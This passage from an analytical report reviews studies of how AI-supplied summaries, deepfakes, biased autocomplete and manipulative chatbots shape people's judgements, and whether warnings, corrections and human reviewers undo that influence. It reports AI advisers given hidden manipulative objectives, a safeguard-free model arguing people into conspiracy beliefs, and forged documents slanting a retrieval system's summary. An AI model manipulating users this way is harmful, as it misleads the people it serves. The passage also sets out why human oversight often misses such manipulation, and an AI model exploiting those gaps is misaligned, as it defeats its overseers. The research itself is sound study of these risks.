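A more serious objection may be that Wu's participants had weak preferences. They agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close. It is easy to defend the other answer if neither seemed much better. A manager who has spent a week comparing three suppliers should have firmer views, unless those views came from a one-page summary.

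How often people notice also depends heavily on the task. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% of manipulations immediately and over half when asked later, while children choosing between toys detected half or more immediately. The kind of change matters too. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* describes earlier research in which eyewitnesses were asked to pick an offender from photographs. They missed 71% to 82% of swaps between two people, but only 12% to 18% of changes from "none of these" to an identification. A manager who had rejected all three suppliers would probably notice if that decision were changed to an approval of Birch.

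Wu also tried a version of the swap on 15 language models by telling each one that it had preferred the answer it actually rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only their choice remained, some accepted it far more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Having a record to compare with evidently helped those models. The human participants had no such record on the screen, which may explain part of their blindness.

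The manager's case differs from all these experiments because the manager really did choose Birch, but someone else supplied the supporting reasons. After a week of telling colleagues how dependable Birch is, the manager may remember this as a personal judgement and forget that it came from the summary. If so, warnings should work less well on people who have already had to defend the decision, though none of these experiments tested that.

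### People misjudge what moved them

A manager who believes the warning may still think it changes nothing, because the summary was only a starting point. *First Impressions* gives some reason to distrust that kind of reasoning.

Participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated it after reading the description, after seeing either the AI summary or the reviews, and after seeing the other. The researchers measured a source's influence by how much the ratings changed after participants saw it. Participants also ranked the description, summary and reviews by helpfulness.

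People ranked the summary as a stronger influence on their ratings than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases. According to the paper, the summary had actually moved their ratings more in 27% to 28% of cases. The true share may be higher, because the paper gives almost the same percentages for just the cases in which people wrongly ranked the reviews higher. Adding the cases in which they correctly ranked the summary higher would bring the total to about 38%.

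Wang, Goyal and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. Many participants were already sceptical of AI summaries, and some wrote that they trusted people over AI, but the summaries influenced them anyway. These sceptical participants would already have agreed with a warning not to trust the summaries too much.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds. People ranked the sources by helpfulness, and a source can be influential without being helpful. The measure of influence is also biased toward whichever source comes first. If a negative summary lowers a rating from 4 to 1, the negative reviews that follow can't lower it any further, even if they would have had the same effect on their own. A participant who ranks the reviews as more helpful may be right that they were better evidence. The comparison was also exploratory, and the rankings did match the measured influence in about two thirds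 of cases. People have some idea of what influenced them, but not enough for the manager to conclude that the summary made no difference.

The order of the sources had a clearer effect. The researchers estimated that a summary shifted attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. People could therefore revise a first impression if they went on to read the reviews, but in practice many shoppers and busy purchasing managers read only the summary.

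### Before or after the decision

Some of these obstacles exist whenever the warning arrives. A recall left out of a summary leaves no trace in the text, even for a forewarned reader, and general suspicion and a preference for polished text can mislead people at any stage. Adopting a choice as one's own and misjudging its causes are mainly problems for a post-disclosure notice, because by then people have a decision to defend. But these problems can begin before the contract is signed, since a summary starts to shape opinion as soon as somebody reads it.

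*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* compared warnings given before and after the manipulation. The 119 participants, mostly psychology students, watched films of minor crimes and picked out the offenders from photographs. Later, they had to justify identifications they had never made. Some heard beforehand that procedural errors can occur in identifications, some heard this afterwards, and some received a fuller explanation afterwards of how the wrong person could end up on trial. A control group got no warning.

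None of the warnings increased the share of manipulations that people detected, but those warned beforehand objected sooner. This could let a witness catch the error before it distorts their memory or affects other evidence, and let the manager catch it before signing.

A forewarned manager can also read the bids and the delivery log before the summary. If people treat supplier summaries as they treated the summaries of reviews, reading these first should reduce the effect of a slanted summary. The manager who gets the message a week later can still open the log, but will already have Birch in mind and may look mainly for signs that it was the right choice.

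## Does knowing about the manipulation undo its influence?

Suppose the IT department investigates further and tells the manager that Birch's on-time rate of 98% is false. The manager believes this and now only has to correct for the false figure, but people often do so only partly. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, only 40% corrected their decision after seeing new evidence. Other experiments used methods ranging from a vague warning to a point-by-point rebuttal, with very different results.

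### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In a classic 1975 study by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers, and then admitted that the scores were made up. Participants who had been told they did well still thought more highly of their ability at the task than those who had been told they did badly. People who had only watched also kept their impressions of the participants' ability. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

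One explanation is that people find reasons for what they have learned, and they still believe those reasons after the information turns out to be false. A participant given a high score might remember being good at reading people, which may be true. The manager may have attributed Birch's 98% to its new factory, which still exists after the manager learns that the figure was false. In the second experiment, some participants also heard an explanation of belief perseverance, which mostly removed their false beliefs about their own ability.

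Research on the continued influence effect deals with a similar problem, usually with news stories. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one corrected this by stating that the closet was empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint or gas to explain features of the fire.

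There are several proposed mechanisms, and each suggests a different remedy:

- The correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, explain that such gaps are uncomfortable, so people fill them with whatever they have, even if it's false. If so, a replacement should help. Johnson and Seifert's readers relied less on the paint and gas when they learned of another cause for the fire.
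- People remember the claim and the correction separately, and the claim can come to mind on its own. A reminder at the moment of decision should then help.
- People don't fully believe the correction. In that case, they need better evidence or a source they trust more.

For the manager, "the 98% is false" leaves a gap, while "the true rate is 88%" fills it.

### A warning that the assistant is biased

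*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested general disclosures in two experiments on autocomplete, which suggests words while a person types. The experiments had 2,582 participants, and *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they worked.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. These writers could accept each suggestion by pressing tab. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

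On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. This included the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion. The list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. About three quarters of the people with AI support considered its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the AI had influenced them.

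In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier. This time they warned some people about the AI's bias before the task and told others about it straight afterwards. Opinions moved towards the AI's position, and neither message reduced the shift.

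The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, though. If the participants were split evenly among the four groups (writing unaided, writing with the AI, and the two disclosure groups), each group had about 275 people. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the experiment would miss a true reduction of 0.2 points about half the time. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the disclosures made no dent in the shift, but also that they didn't "reliably" reduce it, which is the safer description.

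The wording of the warning also matters, and the news reports describe it differently. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, recalls telling people that the AI was going to be biased, or had been. Science News compares the warning to the usual, much weaker disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Neither report mentions telling people which way the AI leaned.

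Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that the AI's arguments come to mind more easily. In the first two cases, a notice after the task comes too late, because people have already made the argument themselves. The third explanation most easily accounts for why opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions.

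*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why a warning beforehand might also fail. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the AI showed them. A warned writer might check every suggestion and agree with it, without thinking of the arguments the AI left out. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study wasn't designed to establish causes.

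### A label on one video

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) gave people a more specific warning, telling them that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake. In two of the three experiments, the video showed John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A comparison group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

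The second experiment, with 275 people, also included a real video of the confession and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table shows the average ratings. The last column uses the same scale to show whether people thought the video was a deepfake.

| Warning before the video | Guilt, fake video | Guilt, real video | Belief that the fake video was fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 |
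| General | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 |

The comparison group's average guilt rating was −0.29, so without a warning the fake confession added 2.43 points. With the specific warning it still added 0.91 points, about 63% less. The general warning reduced the effect by about 58%, and the difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

The general warning did this without making people any more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered guilt ratings for the real confession, so it seems to have made people warier of video as evidence. The specific warning also worked on the real video, where it was false. The share of people who called Carter guilty because of what they saw in that video fell from 90% without a warning to 66% with it.

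Some participants believed the specific warning but still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 28 (54%) still concluded from its content that Carter was guilty, compared with 12% of the comparison group. The third experiment used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Of the 30 warned people who thought it was fake, 15 still relied on it.

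These people may have been more reasonable than they seem. The researchers apparently counted anyone who leaned towards "deepfake" as believing the warning, including those who answered only "maybe yes". Someone who thinks a confession may be fake still has a reason to give it some weight.

Carter is also a fictional character in a fictional deepfake, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, just as viewers of a crime film consider the murderer guilty even though they know the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although they found no sign of it in participants' explanations of their answers. Birch is a real company with a delivery record that the manager can check, so the problem wouldn't arise in the same form.

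Spearing and colleagues found a similar result in two much larger experiments, with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician at the wheel. Some first read a warning that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely to be false. These viewers rated the politician as less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who had only read about the accident did.

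In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, note that people often recommend attacking a source's credibility, but that researchers had hardly tested whether this works. Discrediting the woman helped in this experiment, but even the bad reputation and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect, compared with unwarned viewers who heard that she was a doctor.

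Spearing and colleagues suspect that the video kept its influence because the warning didn't explain who hit the victim if the politician didn't. The word "likely" may also have contributed, since it left open the possibility that the accusation was true.

### Facts and reputations

A correction can change what people believe about a video without changing what they think of the person in it. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, a 2026 study by Hameleers and colleagues, tested this with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands.

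Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes two deepfake videos. One appeared to show the American politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the US Capitol. The other appeared to show Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, giving a speech against immigrants.

Most viewers doubted the manipulated videos but still thought less of the politicians in them, especially politicians they had previously supported. Some viewers then read a fact-check that refuted the statements point by point. They believed the video even less, but their opinion of the politician didn't recover. A media literacy warning before the video had almost no effect.

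People already doubted the videos, so the fact-check had few false beliefs to correct. The result in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* is therefore weak evidence that specific corrections generally fail, but good evidence that they can leave an impression in place.

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish study in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians in them. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, and a follow-up after the debriefing found no lasting effect. This is hard to interpret, because the debriefing may have worked or the effect may have worn off by itself. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than the same claims in plain text, which suggests that findings about fake videos also matter for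 written summaries.

### Naming the tactic during the conversation

The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* disclosed much more than a warning label does. All 488 participants asked for advice from an AI chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them received a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect the reader and described the hidden incentive behind it.

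Participants rated how true a statement was on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points in the direction the adviser wanted without annotations and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining shift is about 0.4 to 6.2 points, so the adviser probably still had a little influence. Some of that influence could date from the first three replies, before the interface disclosed anything.

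The annotations came from the adviser itself, not from a detector. Before writing each reply, the adviser had to plan which tactic and incentive to use, if any, and the interface took the annotations from that plan. The researchers call this an "oracle" design and acknowledge that nobody would have such access to a real manipulative system.

The researchers also tried labelling replies from the text alone. Two of them annotated 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% result therefore shows what accurate annotations can achieve, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce them.

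The annotations may also have looked more protective than they were because the adviser had instructions to back off when a user resisted. If the annotations led people to push back more, the adviser would have manipulated them less, and this would explain part of the 12-point difference. The researchers analysed resistance only in the annotated conversations, so they can't tell how much the annotations increased it. Even in those conversations, about 40% of users' messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the adviser's motives.

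The study also gives some evidence that learning about a hidden incentive after a conversation doesn't fully make up for not knowing about it during the conversation. When the researchers revealed the incentive afterwards, both groups thought less of the advice, but people who had chatted without annotations still rated it more favourably than the annotated group did, by roughly a third to half of a standard deviation. However, the annotated group had also learned about individual tactics, so timing wasn't the only difference. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the original statement again, so we don't know whether the late disclosure undid the 15-point shift.

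### Rebutting the false claims

The largest corrections came from a second conversation. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The first of their three studies, with 1,092 people, used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. When this version argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

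The researchers then told these participants that the AI might have misled them, and checked that they understood. Next, a second AI rebutted the false claims from the first conversation. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. In the second study, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, belief also rose and then fell below its starting point, by 11.9 and 14.6 points respectively.

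People's belief in the theory ended below its starting point, but that doesn't prove that no influence remained. The second AI gave people facts that counted against the theory, which could lower belief even in someone nobody had misled. In the first study, people who heard only arguments against the theory ended 12.1 points below where they started, while people who were misled and then corrected ended only about 4 to 6 points below (the paper's figures don't quite add up). The corrected group may therefore have kept some of the false belief. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of conversation had different instructions and could differ in length.

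The study also had no group that was misled and then left alone, and none that received only the general notice. The researchers measured belief immediately after the rebuttal, so they couldn't tell whether the correction lasted. The second AI had a great advantage over the purchasing manager, because the researchers gave it the whole first conversation and the misleading AI's instructions.

In the third study, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, and it still raised belief in the theories by 4.8 points, apparently by selecting and arranging true facts in misleading ways. The second conversation again reduced belief substantially. A correction can evidently work against slanted framing even when most of the individual claims are true, at least if the corrector knows what the first AI was trying to do.

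### Does specificity explain the difference?

The table arranges the results by how much people learned about the manipulation. These results may not justify the conclusion that specific corrections work and general warnings don't. The percentages for guilt and conspiracy belief are calculated from the published averages.

| Study | What people learned | When | What researchers measured | Influence removed |
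| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, general warning | Deepfakes exist | Before | Judgement of guilt | 58% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant is biased | Before or after | Opinion on an issue | No reduction found |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, specific warning | This video is a deepfake | Before | Judgement of guilt | 63% |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | The tactics and the hidden incentive | During | Belief in a statement | 78% |
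| *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes* | Which statements are false | After | Politician's reputation | No repair found |
| Costello and colleagues | Which claims are false, and why | After | Belief in a conspiracy theory | More than 100% |

The table fits that conclusion only loosely. The vaguest warning removed more than half of the video's effect on guilt ratings, while a detailed fact-check did not improve the politicians' reputations. The studies also differ in many ways besides specificity. A warning label takes seconds to read, whereas the second conversation about a conspiracy theory could run to ten messages from the participant. The amount of public evidence also varies, from plenty about the moon landing to none about John Carter.

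Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, guilt ratings hardly differed between the general and the specific warning, though with only 34 to 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested both kinds of disclosure on a misleading article written by AI. According to Spearing and colleagues' summary, a warning that AI systems can make errors didn't reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the influence.

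The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether a general warning helps by itself, possibly because Clark and Lewandowsky's warning lowered trust in video generally, which looks like a success only when the video is fake. The article experiment supports the more limited conclusion that a general warning can prepare people to accept a specific correction.

The facts a correction offers in place of the false information may matter as much as how specific the correction is. "This video is a deepfake" is specific about the video but doesn't tell people whether Carter took a bribe. The second AI in the conspiracy experiments gave people facts to believe instead. The gap explanation predicts this difference in results, although the longer conversation could also explain it. The most useful message to the manager would therefore compare Birch's true rate of 88% with the other suppliers'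 rates, so that the manager can make the decision again.

Specific disclosures can also do more harm than general ones when they are wrong. Clark and Lewandowsky's false label made people doubt a real confession. A dishonest supplier could do the same by claiming that an accurate report of its late deliveries had been doctored.

Someone has to find the manipulation before anyone can give a correct, specific warning about it. Clark and Lewandowsky had made the fake video themselves, the annotations came from the adviser's own plans, and the second AI had the first one's instructions. The IT department has none of these advantages. Someone has to compare the summary with the delivery log before the department can tell the manager that the true rate is 88%. Until then, it can honestly send only the general notice it began with.

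## What can a human reviewer of AI-assisted decisions be expected to catch?

Many organisations leave it to whoever signs off on a decision, such as the purchasing manager in the supplier case, to find manipulated information. This reviewer will probably miss many of the manipulated cases and, if manipulation is rare, mostly suspect cases that were not manipulated. Legislators nevertheless rely heavily on such reviewers, and the EU has written their role into law.

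### What EU law expects

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan. Article 14 of the Act sets out what oversight involves. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

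- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this duty falls on the company that provides the system, which must design it so that people can do these things. The article doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

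The power to override is the easiest of these to provide, and the purchasing manager already has it. Monitoring for manipulation is harder. A RAG system that faithfully summarises a forged audit of Birch is working as designed, so a manager looking for malfunctions won't find one. Awareness of automation bias may make the manager more careful, but, like a general forewarning, it doesn't show which summaries need extra care.

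The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps if the two make different mistakes, but they may well make the same one if both look at the same doctored photograph.

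As of December 2026, none of these duties apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending regulation postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

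Choosing a supplier of brake cables isn't one of the listed uses, so Article 14 will probably never apply to the bicycle maker's summaries. The company still has to decide how much to rely on its manager's signature.

### Do people have the abilities that these rules assume?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known critique of such rules. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how officials should oversee algorithms, for example when a judge sees a computer's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably carry out the oversight these policies require.

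He argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A human in the loop makes a faulty system look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to justify. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who followed the system's advice rather than on the agency that bought it or the company that sold it. The purchasing manager could likewise be blamed for a forged audit that got into the files through somebody else's carelessness.

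Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why they need an algorithm and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and agencies couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed. They point to studies in which operators did catch a system's errors, and to designs that divide the work more sensibly. In one design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system uses it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from this set.

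That design helps with ordinary uncertainty but offers little protection from manipulation. The stated probability is reliable only while new cases resemble those the developers used to calculate it. Someone who tampers with the inputs can make the system assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and the system would then not refer the case to the person.

Green agrees with Sterz and colleagues that oversight works under some conditions and fails under others, but he wants proof that it works before anyone relies on it. His position looks stronger for manipulated information, because manipulation removes the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues say an overseer must have.

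### One thousand decisions

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 decisions a year, and 10 of them rest on manipulated information. (The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure.) Suppose also that the reviewer does as well as the people who had just learned that someone had manipulated their AI adviser, and so catches 60% of the manipulated decisions and wrongly flags 30% of the rest.

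Caught: 10 × 60% = 6

Missed: 10 − 6 = 4

False alarms: 990 × 30% = 297

Precision: 6 ÷ (6 + 297) ≈ 2%

The reviewer flags 303 decisions, and about one in 50 of these flags is right. If each check takes half an hour, the company spends about 25 hours for every manipulated decision it finds.

The false-positive rate of 30% may be too high for an experienced reviewer. The four radiologists who judged single X-rays had a false-positive rate of 7.6%, but their hit rate was also lower, at 45%. The table shows the effect of changing only the false-positive rate and of using both of the radiologists' rates.

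| Hit rate | False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Manipulated share of approved decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 30% | 6 | 4 | 297 | 2.0% | 0.57% |
| 60% | 7.6% | 6 | 4 | 75 | 7.4% | 0.44% |
| 45% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 75 | 5.6% | 0.60% |

Precision rises, but more than nine in ten flags are still wrong. The last column matters more to a company that relies on approvals. Before the review, 1% of decisions were based on manipulated information, and among approved decisions the share is still about half a percent.

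This improvement doesn't depend much on how common manipulation is. An approval multiplies the odds of manipulation by (1 − H) ÷ (1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-positive rate. For the first reviewer, that is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. If manipulation is rare, most approved decisions will be sound, but most would have been sound without the review too. If half of the decisions were manipulated, 36% of the approved ones would still be manipulated.

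Few people would keep checking if 49 out of 50 of their suspicions turned out to be wrong. A reviewer can avoid most false alarms by being less suspicious. Suppose the first reviewer, after a discouraging year, flags only 1% of the clean decisions. If their ability to tell manipulated decisions from clean ones stays the same (a d′ of 0.78), signal detection theory predicts that they will catch about 6% of the manipulated ones. The reviewer now raises ten false alarms a year, which looks like good professional judgement, but catches only about three manipulated decisions every five years.

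### Why routine review is probably harder

The 60% comes from people who were asked about manipulation shortly after a disclosure. In everyday work, nobody asks a reviewer that question, so the reviewer has to think of manipulation unprompted while also considering price and delivery dates. Participants in an experiment also judge a few cases at most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how reviewers start rubber-stamping when they have to get through many cases, and recommends that overriding the system not hurt a reviewer's career. A manager whose bonus depends on closing contracts quickly has an incentive to review them less carefully.

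Rarity can also make people worse at finding things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who almost never find a target stop expecting one, so they give up searching sooner and need more evidence before they report that they have found something.

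Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) later let people correct their last answer and found that most of the extra misses disappeared. In their task, people had apparently got used to pressing "no" and noticed the mistake a moment too late. But Wolfe and colleagues found in the same year that letting people correct their answers didn't solve the problem in a harder task with images of luggage. Their results also suggested that when targets were rare, people mainly needed more evidence before answering "yes", and were still about as able to tell whether a target was there. False alarms fall as misses rise, as they did for the discouraged reviewer.

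The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and also had radiologists read the set in a session where half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set during normal work and 12% during the session.

These percentages come from visual searches, so they don't carry over directly to reading a supplier summary. The mechanism probably does, because it depends on what people expect and not on what they are looking at. A purchasing manager may also get less feedback than a radiologist, because a missed tumour usually becomes apparent at some point, whereas a manager who picked Birch because of a false figure may never find out.

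The 60% could also be too low, because participants in an invented world couldn't draw on experience as a long-standing buyer can. A reviewer may also have the original records, and can then compare two numbers instead of judging a text. The 60% is therefore probably too high for a reviewer who has only the summary and many cases to get through, but too low for one with good records and time to read them.

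### Checking answers from an AI that is usually right

In all of these calculations, the reviewer looks for manipulation, but most reviewers only try to judge whether the AI's answer is correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people do this when they know that the AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In one study, 106 paid freelancers in the UK each answered 48 difficult questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which answer was right. They then saw an answer with reasons from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which was right 75% of the time. After that, they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without help from other AI systems.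 Half of them also received a checklist written by GPT-4.

Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. They would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer unread. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group, who earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer.

The participants' explanations suggest how this happened. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, quotes people who became more confident because nothing they read contradicted the AI. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed" the AI's answer and concluded that the answer must be right.

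It's reasonable to trust an answer more after it survives a search that would usually expose a wrong one. But these searches often couldn't do that, because the participants didn't know enough about surgery or Lojban to recognise a contradiction. Experts who looked at the questions the AI had got wrong thought only 39% of the items on the list would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The purchasing manager has the same problem after searching for complaints about Birch and finding none.

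Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. This is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of confirmation bias from that of the questions' difficulty, because no large group did the research before seeing the AI's answer. Ten people worked without any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as the others. Two of them got 88% and 90% right, better than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while another two did very badly. With only ten people, these results could be due to chance, but the comparison would be worth repeating with a larger group.

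Participants could partly tell good answers from bad ones, since they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed four questions each with an older model, GPT-3.5, and half of them first read an argument from the model for each of the two answers. Overall, this made no significant difference, but people who had read both were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong. In the supplier case, a reviewer could similarly ask the model for the best argument for Alder as well as for Birch. That might expose a slanted summary, although a model that draws on forged documents will use them in both arguments.

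Some people in this earlier experiment also caught the model's errors by questioning it. The researchers looked at 72 conversations in which the participant gave the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, the participant got it to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. Questioning works when the model's answers are inconsistent, but a model that has been given a forged delivery report can repeat the same 98% however often the manager asks.

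These studies used non-experts, questions with two possible answers, and models that are now old. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker among expert reviewers.

But expertise didn't remove the problem in a randomised trial with doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included judging its output critically. One group had access to ordinary recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

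Training therefore didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice, which is a reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias will be enough under Article 14. But half the advice was wrong and scores fell by only about 12 points, so the doctors must have rejected or ignored much of the wrong advice. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

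### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

In some jobs, the reviewer watches an AI agent act and can stop it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this arrangement on websites with "dark patterns", which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. For example, one site had an already ticked box for sharing personal data, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart.

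The 22 participants did eight tasks by themselves and supervised eight others, each on a site with one such deception. Nobody told them the study was about deceptive design. For the supervised tasks, they watched recordings of Operator, a web agent from OpenAI. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping it.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided 72% of the deceptions when working alone and 85% when supervising. The paper reports that supervisors were less likely to fall for the deception in 14 tasks, but its table shows that they did better in ten, the same in four and worse in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the percentages for individual tasks are rough.

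It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the supervision. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 deceptions by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The table separates these two groups of tasks.

| Deception | Avoided alone | Avoided as supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
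| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of these five, where Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other 11, which Operator had avoided | 90% | 98% |

For the other 11 tasks, a supervisor who let the recording run would usually have passed, so success may be due to the agent. The first five tasks are a better test of the person. Avoidance on these rose from 33% to 54%, perhaps because the agent paused when the user had a decision to make. Participants nearly always examined what the agent was doing when it explicitly asked for confirmation, but they mostly accepted its choices between these requests.

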